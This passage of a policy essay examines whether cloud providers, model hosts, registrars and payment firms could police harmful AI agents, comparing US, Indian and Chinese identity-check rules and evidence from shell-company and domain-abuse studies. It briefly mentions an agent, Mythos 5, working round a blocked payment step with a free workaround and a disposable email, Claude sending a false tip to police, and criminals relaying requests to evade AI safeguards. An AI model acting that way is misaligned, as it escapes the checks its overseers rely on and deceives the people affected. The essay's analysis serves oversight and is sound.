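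The group consider three methods: checking customers' identities, monitoring content and looking for unusual patterns of computing. To them, content monitoring seems most practical where the provider also serves the model, since software could limit logging to cases where it detects a specific kind of misuse. They question whether monitoring on the necessary scale would be legal and affordable for providers. Unusual computing patterns might reveal tasks that need long runs, such as searching code for vulnerabilities, but the group aren't sure that such use would stand out.

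AISI's December hacking test gives some support to that doubt. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost about $11 an hour, far below the $80 an hour that Runpod lets a new customer spend. The comparison is loose because the first figure is for using a hosted model and the second is for renting machines, but a provider would not find either amount unusual.

Goemans and colleagues think the methods are most promising when combined. If a filter detected dangerous content while a customer's computing use was also rising sharply, the provider might be justified in inspecting selected logs, unless the activity fitted a verified customer's normal business. This is sensible for a company that hosts models, but a company that only rents out servers has no content filter.

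Ansari examined twenty methods of monitoring, checking or restricting models while they run, and found that fifteen already have some commercial basis at large providers. Thirteen of the twenty were adequate against an unskilled person misusing a hosted service. None was adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state, mainly because it can run models on its own machines. Across deployers of all three levels of ability, only 11 of 60 ratings were "adequate".

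The ratings are largely one person's judgement. A second rater checked the readiness ratings for seven of the methods and agreed exactly on five. The study mostly covers companies that serve models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Still, the pattern is plausible, and it suggests that providers have considerable control over people who use their models and much less over people who bring their own.

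### The open-weight objection

People who want to avoid a model host's checks can run an open-weight model, and its developer can't make them keep the safety filters. The leading open-weight models may not refuse much in the first place. In one evaluation, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai refused none of the hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks it received, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

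This would matter less if open-weight models were far behind closed ones. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language models, calculated in December 2026 that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed model. The gap in hacking ability seems to be larger. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In July, AISI estimated it at four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

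*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trail closed ones by four to six months on public tests and by eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. The larger gap may be more accurate for new tasks, because developers can prepare for public questions. On either estimate, an ability that model hosts restrict today will probably be available without restrictions within a year.

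Open-weight models can already do serious damage. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM 5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks, for about $1,000 each. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) concludes from a joint warning by the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) that the agencies no longer think anyone can reserve powerful hacking tools for well-meaning users.

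The objection is very strong against rules that apply only to model hosts, but weaker against rules for cloud providers, because the files still have to run somewhere. Kimi K3, released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Tunguz. Even if each parameter takes up only half a byte, the model fills 1.4 terabytes of memory, or eighteen data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each. Few people own such a machine, so most who want to run a model of this size have to rent one from a company that bills them, holds their account and can shut the machine off.

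Many people who use open-weight models don't run the files themselves. Companies other than the developer also host these models and sell access to them. According to Technically, Chinese open-weight models now account for most of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts. OpenRouter's customers may not be typical, but their choices show that an open-weight model often has a host. That host could check requests and cut off a customer's key just as Anthropic or OpenAI can, although it may have less interest in doing so.

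The reply works less well for smaller models. The smallest of the early 2026 open-weight models listed in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) has 3 billion parameters and fits easily on a laptop. Small models can also make up for some of their weakness by working longer. Goemans and colleagues cite a model with 4 billion parameters that performed about as well as larger models such as OpenAI's o3-mini after researchers had it make many attempts at each problem and combine them. A criminal who wants convincing fake emails from a bank doesn't need the best model in the world. So it is fair to say that the most capable open-weight agents need rented machines, but not that most open-weight agents do. The share that could run on home computers will probably grow.

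Renting also helps enforce rules only if the provider has a reason to act. A customer running Kimi K3 for fraud would rent the same machines as one running it for a translation business and keep them equally busy, so the provider couldn't tell the two apart from machine type or usage level.

### Other places to put a rule

Besides cloud providers, an agent depends on other companies, such as domain registrars, which sell web addresses, and payment firms, which handle its deployer's money.

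| Company | What it can see | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | The account, the machines and their traffic | Agents on private hardware; harmful agents that look ordinary |
| Model host | Every request and reply | Open-weight models that deployers run themselves |
| Payment firm | Who pays whom, and how much | Agents that use free services, stolen logins or cryptocurrency |
| Domain registrar | Who claims to have registered a web address | Agents that work through existing websites and email services |
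| Website the agent visits | What the agent does there | Who started the agent, and what it does elsewhere |

Model hosts see the most, because the agent's instructions and plans pass through their machines. They also have most of the tools that Ansari examined, including filters, limits on use and ways to suspend a customer. But AWS sells a filter that customers can configure, whereas OpenAI offers a free checking service that customers have to call themselves. A law that required "output filtering" without defining it would mean different things at different hosts. Some companies sell both models and computing power, and Heim and colleagues warn that a provider has less reason to be strict when the customer is its own AI division or a close partner.

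In the PyPI case, Mythos 5 couldn't pay for a phone number, but this delayed it only briefly because it found a free workaround. Payment firms can make an agent's work slower and more expensive, especially if it has to keep renting machines for months, but they can see how much a purchase costs and rarely know what it is for.

Registrars matter mainly when an agent needs its own web address, such as for a fake bank website. A registrar can quickly end that fraud by taking down the address, but the agent keeps running and its deployer can buy a similar address.

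Websites can stop an agent wherever it runs and whichever model it uses. Philadelphia's police department needed only a spam filter to catch Claude's false tip, and PyPI could have blocked the disposable email service. But every site has to protect itself, and volunteers or very small organisations run many of them. A rule for a few dozen large cloud providers would be far easier to enforce.

### The four cases

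Cloud rules do almost nothing in Case A. The plumbing supplier is a genuine customer, its agent uses little computing power, and the harness may run on an office computer. Even if it runs on a rented server, the provider sees only encrypted messages going to a model host and to another firm's purchasing system, as it would with any business software. The model host had a better chance to intervene, because the request to use the password passed through its machines. The other firm could have prevented the login by requiring a second code.

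Cloud providers can help most in Case B. No model host is involved, so the cloud provider may be the only company that can stop the agent itself. It probably won't notice the fraud on its own, because a server that writes emails looks like many others. Once a bank or the police complain, the provider can shut the server down and hand over the addresses from which the criminal logged in, which may be more useful than his false name. If he uses a small model, he can then run it on a computer at home instead of renting another server. In that case, the email service and the pensioners' banks are better placed to act.

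Case C suits the securer, and monitoring without reading works best here. If the architects' account has only ever stored drawings and now connects to thousands of unfamiliar addresses at night, the provider can see the change in its traffic records. If the thieves also rent GPUs to run their own model, the rental shows up in the bill. The practice might have started using new rendering software, which would explain the GPUs but not the connections. The provider could call the practice before closing anything, or switch off only the new machines, which would keep the drawings available.

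In Case D, the provider has everything it needs to act but no reason to investigate. The programmer's server is cheap and steady, her card works, and an agent that reads public pages and sends a few emails a day produces no unusual traffic. Her contact details are correct, so a single message might resolve the problem, but the provider is unlikely to send one until somebody complains.

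## Know-your-customer rules for cloud computing

The criminal in Case B can rent a server under a false name because neither American nor EU law generally requires cloud providers to check customers' names. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule would require them to confirm and record who a customer is before serving them, and to watch for warning signs afterwards. Governments first imposed such rules on banks to make money laundering harder.

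American rules and proposals for cloud computing target foreign hackers, large training runs and Chinese companies that rent chips they can't buy. Rules in India and China cover almost anyone who rents a server, though neither country wrote them with AI agents in mind.

### The parts of a check

KYC has five parts, and a law may require only some of them. Identification means asking customers who they are and recording the answer. The criminal in Case B types in a name and address, and the provider stores both. Verification means checking the answer against something he can't easily invent, such as a passport or an entry in a company register. A provider that treats a successful payment as enough proof may accept him as a customer.

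When the customer is a company, the provider also needs to check who owns it, because a genuine firm can hide the person who runs it. Banks look for the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the firm, and American banking rules of 2016 set the ownership threshold at 25%. If a criminal bought a dormant company and rented servers in its name, the registration papers would be real, and only a check on ownership would lead to the criminal.

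The other two parts, continuing monitoring and reporting, come after the account opens. A bank compares what customers do with what they said they would do. If the two don't match, it may have to report its suspicion to a government office, usually without telling the customer. Cloud providers monitor for abuse and unpaid bills, but they generally have no such office to report to. So when one provider closes a fraudster's account, the next provider may never hear about the fraud.

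### Checks at the cloud provider and at the model host

A single agent can involve two KYC checks. The cloud provider's customer is whoever rents the machine running the harness, and the model host's customer is whoever holds the API key. These may be different people, and neither company normally sees the other's records.

A cloud provider's check connects a name to a machine and its network address, which is often all that a victim has, while a host's check connects a name to the agent's instructions. The host can also ask for more proof from customers who want riskier abilities, because it controls which models and safeguards each account gets. But Case B has no host, so a law that covered only hosts would miss the criminal.

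The large American hosts have started checking some customers voluntarily. OpenAI's identity check covers the first two parts of KYC, but only for particular models. Anthropic asks customers for documents after flagging them, whereas KYC usually starts with the documents.

Since September 2025, Anthropic's terms have also excluded companies that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in countries it doesn't serve, such as China. The rule resembles a bank's check for the beneficial owner, but it only concerns where the parent company is based, so it would not expose a fraudster using a local firm as a front. These are company policies, and the hosts can loosen them whenever they like.

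### American proposals, 2021 to 2024

On 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984. The order directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) to verify the identity of foreign customers. IaaS means renting out computers, storage or networks on which customers can run software they choose. The order described foreign hackers who rented American servers, attacked from them, then moved to new servers and destroyed the evidence before investigators could obtain the records. Investigators face the same difficulty when deployers move an AI agent from one provider to another.

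The order gave Commerce 180 days to propose rules, but the proposal took three years, and by then advanced AI had become a second reason for it. Egan and Heim's 2023 paper proposed a KYC scheme that would apply above a threshold of computing power, set high enough to exempt ordinary developers and revised as the technology changed. Above the threshold, providers would identify customers, keep records and report high-risk customers. The government would need staff who understood the industry well enough to run the scheme, and other countries would need to adopt something similar, or customers could rent elsewhere. Egan and Heim also wanted to close a gap in the export controls, which stopped some companies from buying advanced chips but not from renting them.

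President Biden's Executive Order 14110 covered part of this in October 2023. It directed the Commerce Department to require cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help in cyberattacks. On 29 January 2024, Commerce published one proposed rule to carry out both orders.

Under the proposal, every American IaaS provider would have had to write and follow a customer identification programme. For each foreign customer it would have recorded:

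- name, address, email address and telephone number
- how the customer paid, and where the money came from
- the network addresses from which the customer used the account, with dates and times
- for a company, its beneficial owners, using a 25% ownership threshold or substantial control

Providers would have had to keep the records for two years after the customer closed or last used the account, and certify to Commerce each year that their programme was up to date. They would have been allowed to verify identities with documents or by other means, depending on their size and the risk. They would also have had to set out in the programme what they would do if verification failed, including when they would refuse or close an account.

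Customers were exempt if they and all their beneficial owners were American. To apply that exemption, a provider would still have had to collect enough information from every customer to tell who was foreign. Commerce could also exempt a provider that ran an approved programme for detecting and deterring abuse. This second exemption is relevant to agents because it would have let a provider closely monitor what customers did instead of verifying who they were.

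The proposal addressed two ways to avoid an identity check. It counted free and trial offers as IaaS, and it would have required American providers to make sure that their foreign resellers ran their own identification programmes, and to drop those that didn't. Under a separate duty to report training, providers would have had 15 days to report after learning that a foreign customer's work could produce a large model of the relevant kind. They would not have had to report a customer for running an agent, however dangerous its task.

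Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports but left his own 2021 order in place. No final rule appears to have followed. Sanctions law still forbids American providers to serve certain people, but providers have no general federal duty to find out who rents their machines.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, has since used those controls to reach some cloud customers. Its new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), amends the export regulations and does not revive the 2024 proposal. BIS published the rule on 19 November 2026, and it took effect the same day, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). As an interim final rule, it already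 binds companies while BIS collects comments until 19 January 2027.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wants to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around its chip restrictions, according to its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest chip importers as the United States tightened controls on chip sales to China. Chinese companies appeared to be free to rent time on the imported chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

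The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips, or servers that contain them, to certain data centres outside the United States. A supplier needs the licence if it has "knowledge" that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) to covered companies. US export rules use TPP to measure chips' computing power. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The data centre can be in any foreign country. According to the National Law Review article, the rule does not apply to data centres inside the United States because their chips have not been exported.

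Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips to a data centre in Norway. The data centre says it will rent 800 of them to a firm registered in Singapore, whose parent company is headquartered in Shanghai. The firm is covered because of its parent, and 800 H100s total about 12.7 million TPP. The manufacturer therefore needs a licence, even though both the buyer and its customer are outside China.

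The manufacturer can't avoid this by not asking. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains. Under a note to the rule, suppliers are also expected to obtain information about the data centre's own KYC checks, including whether anyone in a covered country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of its customers. If the Norwegian data centre can't or won't answer, BIS will presume that the manufacturer knows, unless the manufacturer resolves the doubt before the sale.

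The checks ask about ownership and control as well as headquarters, which seems to be more than the licence requirement needs, since it depends on headquarters. Jones Day describes companies owned or controlled from the listed countries as covered too, but the official summary mentions only headquarters and ultimate parents. According to the National Law Review article, BIS says it wants to keep companies from escaping the rule through restructurings and spin-offs. A cautious supplier will probably make further enquiries before serving a customer with a large Chinese shareholding.

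Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that BIS also counts computing power rented by a customer from an unrestricted country if that customer trains models for a covered company or supplies models to it. A company that rents chips in Norway to host a model might therefore have to find out who is buying access to the model. This is the closest the rule comes to addressing agents, and it still screens only for companies from particular countries.

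Licensing duties continue after the sale. If the Singapore firm first rents 400 chips and later takes 800, the change of use counts as a new transfer and the data centre needs its own licence. The duty falls on whoever holds the chips, including operators that had no part in importing them, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Suppliers that ship without a licence must warn recipients about this and tell them to follow the KYC guidance in the export rules, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Data centres that were already over the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop, if the supplier reports it.

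A second requirement depends on the country that receives the chips. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. Suppliers that use this exemption have to file monthly reports. Holland & Knight also list the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for deals that involve only preapproved companies.

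In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had already agreed to consider sales to China of chips below 21,000 TPP, such as Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of presuming refusal. One condition was that buyers run KYC checks to prevent unauthorised remote access.

The November rule may not survive in its present form. BIS advised in 2009 and confirmed in 2014 that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its powers to cloud computing, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the authority for every part of the rule without that act.

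BIS also maintains that a 2023 rule already required a licence when a covered company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It invites companies that broke this rule to come forward. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deals contestable. If it is legally doubtful that export controls cover cloud rental on this scale, they are a poor basis for checking someone who rents a single server.

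### How large 12 million TPP is

TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP. Dividing 12 million by 15,832 gives just under 758, so it takes 758 H100s to cross the threshold.

An eight-chip H100 server can run many of the open-weight models that an agent might use, and its 126,656 TPP is about 1% of the trigger. The table uses the National Law Review's estimates of TPP per chip and, for Kimi K3, the earlier calculation of eighteen 80-gigabyte chips.

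| Equipment | TPP | Share of the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap server without a GPU, running only a harness | 0 (no controlled chips) | 0% |
| One H100 | 15,832 | 0.13% |
| Server with eight H100s | 126,656 | 1.1% |
| Eighteen H100s, enough memory for one copy of Kimi K3 | 284,976 | 2.4% |
| Server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300s | 432,000 | 3.6% |
| 758 H100s | 12,000,656 | Just over 100% |

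A Chinese company that was a data centre's only covered customer could run 42 copies of Kimi K3 on 756 H100s without triggering the rule. Each copy could serve many agents at once. At an illustrative price of $3 per chip per hour, renting enough chips to trigger the rule would cost nearly $2,300 an hour, while Runpod allows a new customer to spend $80 an hour.

But the threshold is low for a rule about training. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have allowed each customer 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the threshold. A company with 757 H100s would need nearly 20 years to complete the training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations that Heim and colleagues describe.

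The threshold seems to apply to the total computing power that all covered companies receive from a data centre or a linked group of them, so even small customers could count towards it. Ninety-five Chinese firms that each rented one eight-chip H100 server would together exceed it. A foreign data-centre operator that wants to stay below the threshold has reason to ask about the ownership of every customer that rents its advanced chips, however few. The rule gives the operator no reason to ask what customers are running, or to check a British fraudster further once it is satisfied that he isn't acting for a Chinese company.

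### Rules that already cover ordinary customers

India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, issued directions in April 2022 that apply to data centres, cloud providers and companies that rent out virtual private servers or run virtual private networks. The directions set no minimum threshold. Providers must record each customer's validated name, address and contact numbers, the dates of hire, the network addresses they assign, the email and network addresses used at sign-up, and the time of sign-up. They must also record the customer's "ownership pattern" and purpose for hiring the service. They must keep these records for at least five years after the customer leaves.

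CERT-In's FAQ says the directions also apply to foreign companies that serve users in India, which may be why AWS asks some customers with Indian accounts for extra verification. The directions cover identification, verification and, in general terms, ownership, which is more than the 2024 US proposal did for domestic customers.

The purpose field is the closest any of these rules comes to requiring customers to declare that they are running an agent. The plumbing supplier could truthfully write "invoicing" without disclosing that the software can log in to other firms' systems, and the fraudster could write the same thing. A provider would need to ask a more precise question, such as whether the software sends messages or makes purchases without a person approving each one.

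China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires companies to obtain real identity information before they connect users to the internet or register web addresses for them. The Anti-Telecom and Online Fraud Law, in force since December 2022, explicitly applies the same duty to server hosting and cloud services. It also requires internet companies to re-verify accounts that show signs of fraud, and to restrict or suspend them where national rules call for it. This would at least give the provider in Case B a legal reason to re-check a customer whose server had begun sending messages to pensioners.

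China also has an identity rule for model hosts. Its provisions on "deep synthesis" took effect in January 2023 and cover software that generates text, images or sound. They require services to authenticate users by phone number, identity number, company code or the national online identity system, and services may not let unauthenticated users publish through them. Someone running an agent on a hosted model in China could therefore have their identity checked twice, once for the API key and once for the server.

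The EU has no rule as general. Its Digital Services Act requires online marketplaces to collect and check the identity of traders who sell to consumers, and its NIS2 cybersecurity directive requires domain registrars to collect and verify their customers' contact details. Neither requires a cloud provider to identify the person who rents a server. The EU's e-evidence regulation lets investigators in one member state order a provider in another to hand over customer data, but does not require the provider to collect customers' real names. In the UK, the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 require larger cloud providers to manage security risks and report serious incidents, but not to identify their customers.

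| Rule | Customers it covers | What triggers the check | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US proposal of January 2024 | Foreign customers of American providers and their foreign resellers | Opening an account, including a free trial | Apparently never finalised |
| US remote-access rule | Customers of data centres outside the US, to find links to 22 countries and Macau | More than 12 million TPP for covered companies | In force since 19 November, open for comment |
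| India's CERT-In directions | All customers of cloud and server companies serving India | Hiring the service | In force |
| China's real-name laws | Users of internet, cloud and generative AI services in China | Signing up, with a second check on suspicion of fraud | In force |

### What a rule for agents would have to change

The architects, the plumbing supplier and the freelance programmer may all live in the same country as their providers, and American policy has so far not covered such customers. The criminal in Case B could avoid a rule that applies only to foreigners by claiming to be local. A rule for agents would therefore have to cover domestic customers. In the United States this would probably require an act of Congress, because the 2021 order relies on emergency powers over dealings in which a foreigner has an interest.

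It would also need to name more kinds of company. The American definition of IaaS depends on whether customers can run software they choose, which fits a rented server with a harness on it. It fits a model host poorly, because the host's customers send text to a model the host has already installed. It fits a company that sells finished agents even less well. Lawmakers who copied the definition would cover the machines in Case B and probably miss the only company in Case A that processes the agent's requests.

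It is hard to set a threshold of computing power above which providers must check a customer's identity, because an agent harness needs so little that any threshold low enough to catch it would also catch every small website. India and China avoid this problem by requiring checks on every customer, which is simple to apply and leaves no threshold for customers to stay below. But millions of people who will never run an agent then have to hand over personal details, which providers have to store safely.

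Lawmakers could instead divide the work according to where the model runs. Cloud providers would verify anyone who rents enough GPUs for a large open-weight model, perhaps starting at one eight-chip server, and model hosts would verify customers who want the abilities most useful for hacking or fraud. Customers could not easily avoid the first check by renting one chip from each of eight companies, because a large model runs very slowly without fast connections between its chips. This arrangement would inconvenience far fewer people, but it would miss a criminal running a small model on a single GPU.

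Providers could also check customers' identities when they ask for something risky. AWS already blocks the channel that mail servers use to send email directly, and customers who want it open have to explain why. A rule could require identity checks for that kind of request, or for giving an agent permission to rent more machines. Providers could run these checks without reading anyone's files. The checks would miss the supplier's invoice agent, however, because it sends email through the firm's ordinary mailbox.

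The rules for resellers need to be clearer. The 2024 proposal dealt with foreign resellers of servers, but a domestic company can also buy model access in bulk and sell finished agents to thousands of customers through a few keys. The host would then have verified the reseller but know nothing about the deployers. One solution would be to follow the remote-access rule, under which a seller must confirm that its reseller carries out checks, and a lack of confirmation counts against the seller. For agents, the reseller would verify each deployer and keep the record, and the host or cloud provider would need a way to get that record quickly when something went wrong. Each extra company in the chain adds delay, during which the agent may still be running.

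Free trials are easier to bring under the rules, because the American proposal already had wording for them. They matter because a provider that asks for no payment may know only a customer's email address, and an agent can get one for itself, as Mythos 5 did. A provider could let unverified customers try its machines while blocking access to the wider internet. Customers could still learn from the trial, but it would be nearly useless for running an agent.

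Even a perfect check at sign-up identifies only the account holder. The rule would help in Case C only if it required a new check when an established account suddenly started renting GPUs or opening thousands of connections. A milder measure would suit Case D. Domain registrars have long had to ask their customers once a year whether their contact details are still correct. A cloud provider could similarly ask the programmer whether she still wants the server, and switch it off if she did not reply after several reminders. But she might say yes out of habit, or miss the messages because of an email filter.

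## Whether identity checks would stop harmful agents

Under a strict KYC rule, the criminal in Case B would have to show a passport before renting a server. Supporters hope he would either give up or leave a trail. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for controlling the training of the largest models, argues that verified identities, declared purposes and auditable records deter misuse. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, gives the example of a model host that might help a genuine security firm look for weaknesses in a bank's systems but should not help an unknown customer in North Korea do the same.

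Applied to agents, the argument has four premises:

1. A check would identify harmful deployers or put them off.
2. Providers can tell the warning signs of a harmful agent from normal use.
3. When a provider reports a suspicious customer, somebody acts on the report.
4. The harm avoided is worth more than the cost.

The most detailed case against know-your-customer (KYC) checks is a November 2026 essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington. It divides the argument for KYC into eight steps and disputes seven. Its main example is a rule that would make AI labs track customers who do "cyber-related" work, so some of its points apply better to model hosts than to companies that rent out servers. It does accept KYC when a lab gives a few partners early access to its most capable systems.

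Cato would first try heavier penalties, better-funded investigators and better security, which it says nobody has tested properly. Better security would help in Case C. But penalties mainly deter people who expect to be caught, and better-funded investigators still can't get a customer's real name from a provider that never checked it.

### Evidence from shell companies

Researchers have tested identity rules in finance by posing as customers. A shell company is a firm with no real business of its own. Most are legal, but one that nobody can trace to its owner is very useful to a money launderer. International standards require that authorities be able to find the owner, so in practice the firms that set up companies must collect identity documents.

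For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 of these firms in 182 countries. The emails came from 21 invented consultants who wanted to set up a company, pay less tax and keep their affairs confidential, and asked what documents they would need. In the basic version, the consultant lived in a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway. Other versions made him look riskier, mentioned the penalties for breaking the rules, or offered extra money for confidentiality. The researchers assigned the versions at random, so differences between the replies should reflect what the emails said.

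Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, including 22% that asked for none. The table gives results for the international sample as shares of all emails sent.

| Customer | Emails | Offered a company without any ID | Asked for certified ID | Did not reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 1,118 | 8.7% | 18.9% | 44.9% |
| Government procurement consultant from a very corrupt country | 429 | 8.9% | 15.2% | 53.6% |
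| Consultant to Muslim charities, with links to terrorism-risk countries | 425 | 5.4% | 15.3% | 58.1% |
| Mentioned penalties | 383 | 7.6% | 15.9% | 49.6% |
| Offered to pay extra | 381 | 6.0% | 14.2% | 49.9% |

The customer who looked corrupt could get an anonymous company about as easily as the harmless customer could. The firms were more careful with the possible terrorist, but mostly by not answering him.

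The researchers repeated the test in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 more approaches. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that 10% of these produced an offer without any ID, up from 8.7% a decade earlier, although many governments had tightened their rules in between. The samples differ, so the small rise may mean nothing, but there is no sign of improvement. Banks did little better. *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) reports that banks around the world, when asked for accounts, barely distinguished between risky shell companies and innocuous ones.

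Many of the firms faced no inspections, which may partly explain why these results look so bad for KYC. The United States did not license or regulate company-formation firms at the time of the first study, and only 10 of the 1,722 firms in a separate American sample asked for notarised documents. Several countries that did regulate such firms had near-perfect records. In the first round, a customer had to approach more than 25 firms in offshore centres before one offered an anonymous company, compared with about 10 in the rich countries of the OECD.

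Supervised firms can carry out identity checks, but a criminal needs only one firm that doesn't. If each approach has a one-in-ten chance of success, someone who writes to 22 firms has about a 90% chance of at least one offer. A criminal could write to that many firms in an afternoon, or have an AI agent do it. A study of American banks by Gao, Pacelli and Schneemeier (2022) suggests that criminals and lax banks tend to do business with each other.

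### Evidence from domain names and stolen accounts

Web addresses resemble servers more than bank accounts do, because people buy them online, cheaply and often in bulk. *INFERMAL* (2025) examines which features of domain registrars, the companies that sell web addresses, are associated with registrations for phishing, the use of fake messages and websites to steal passwords or money. Registrars with strict restrictions on registration had 63% fewer malicious domains. Those that let software open accounts or register domains automatically had 401% more, and each dollar off the price was associated with 49% more. Other features of the registrars may explain part of these differences. The finding on automation matters most for agents, because a deployer whose software can open accounts can replace each one as soon as a provider closes it.

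In November 2017, the organisation that runs Denmark's .dk domain found 3,075 web shops that were probably scams, nearly 7% of all active .dk shops. It then tightened identity checks and took down addresses whose owners could not or would not identify themselves. By the end of March 2018, the number had fallen by 85%, to 475, according to DIFO's *Significantly fewer scam web shops in the .dk zone*. Such a quick fall is hard to explain without the checks. But the count covers only .dk, so it would miss any scammers who reopened their shops under .com.

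Abuse concentrates where sellers are lenient. The consultancy Interisle told a committee of governments that 88% of the domain names sold by one registrar were malicious. Criminals buy domains in large numbers and come back for more, so a registrar with thin profit margins has a reason to keep them as customers. A small hosting company may well be in the same position.

Criminals can also avoid the check by using an account that somebody else has already verified. Google's security teams found compromised identities in 83% of the intrusions into cloud and online software services that they studied from the second half of 2025, according to Expert Insights' *83% of Breaches Now Tied to Account Compromise, Google Warns* (2026). In Google's own cloud, weak or missing credentials accounted for 47.1% of incidents in the first half of that year, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons*,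 and 27% in the second half, according to ISMS.online's *The path of least resistance*. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) explains that attackers turned to flaws in software that customers had installed and not updated, so the fall does not mean that customers' accounts became safe.

These percentages cover only break-ins, not accounts that criminals opened themselves, so we can't use them to estimate what share of harmful agents run on stolen accounts. They do show that attackers have a well-practised alternative to signing up. Attackers also steal credentials for AI services. Help Net Security reports that a group called TeamPCP did this in attacks that Mandiant investigated in March 2026. Other criminals have built systems that register accounts automatically and pass requests through relays to get around AI companies' safeguards and billing limits. An identity check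 would make automatic registration harder but wouldn't stop someone from using a stolen key.

### Telling a harmful customer from an ordinary one

Cato imagines two people who give a model the same instruction to map a network's exposed services. One is testing the defences of a rural hospital system, and the other belongs to a ransomware gang. The host can't tell from the request which is which.

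This example partly supports know-your-customer (KYC) checks. If requests from an honest firm and a criminal look the same, the customer's identity is one of the few things that could distinguish them. Cato replies that honest firms will describe their work truthfully and criminals will pretend to be honest firms, so the scheme will "filter for candor, more so than criminality".

That objection works well against a form with a box for "purpose", such as the one Indian providers have to keep, but it is weaker if someone checks the answer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that exporters and cloud providers compare a customer's declared use with company registers, annual reports and financial statements. A ransomware gang would have trouble producing a plausible history as a security company, though it could buy or impersonate one. An independent researcher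 would also have trouble passing such a check, because individuals don't publish annual reports. Even for large AI developers, Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, expected providers to depend on customers for much of the information that the American proposal of that year required.

The Cato Institute (2026) also objects that nobody can say where risky work begins. "Cyber-related activity" could include routine software updates, and a lab that faces penalties for missing a dangerous customer would flag every doubtful case. Cato gives an example from banking rules. When a federal order widened what some small American businesses had to report, one estimated that it would go from nine reports a week to 50,000.

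Customers can also split their activity to stay below a limit. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and some people break the law by splitting their deposits to avoid the report. Cato thinks splitting would be cheaper and harder to spot in AI, where a deployer can spread work across accounts, providers and open-weight models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also warns that customers can divide their computing between providers or countries.

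Banks partly solve this problem by adding up a customer's cash transactions over a day, even if the customer used several branches or accounts. According to the IRS (2026), 89.1% of its 2025 criminal investigations in which the main subject had a cash report included at least one report that combined transactions in this way. A cloud provider could add up usage across accounts only if it knew that they belonged to one person, which is a reason to verify identity. It would still miss what the customer did with other providers. American banks may share information about suspected money laundering, and more than 7,200 financial institutions have registered to do so. Cloud providers would need a similar arrangement to detect activity spread across companies.

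### What happened to 28.7 million bank reports

Cato's most striking evidence concerns the Bank Secrecy Act, the American law behind most bank reporting. Cato writes that in a single year the law cost $59 billion, produced 28 million reports and led to only 275 investigations by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. The figures come from another Cato publication, *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (Anthony, 2026), and each needs some explanation.

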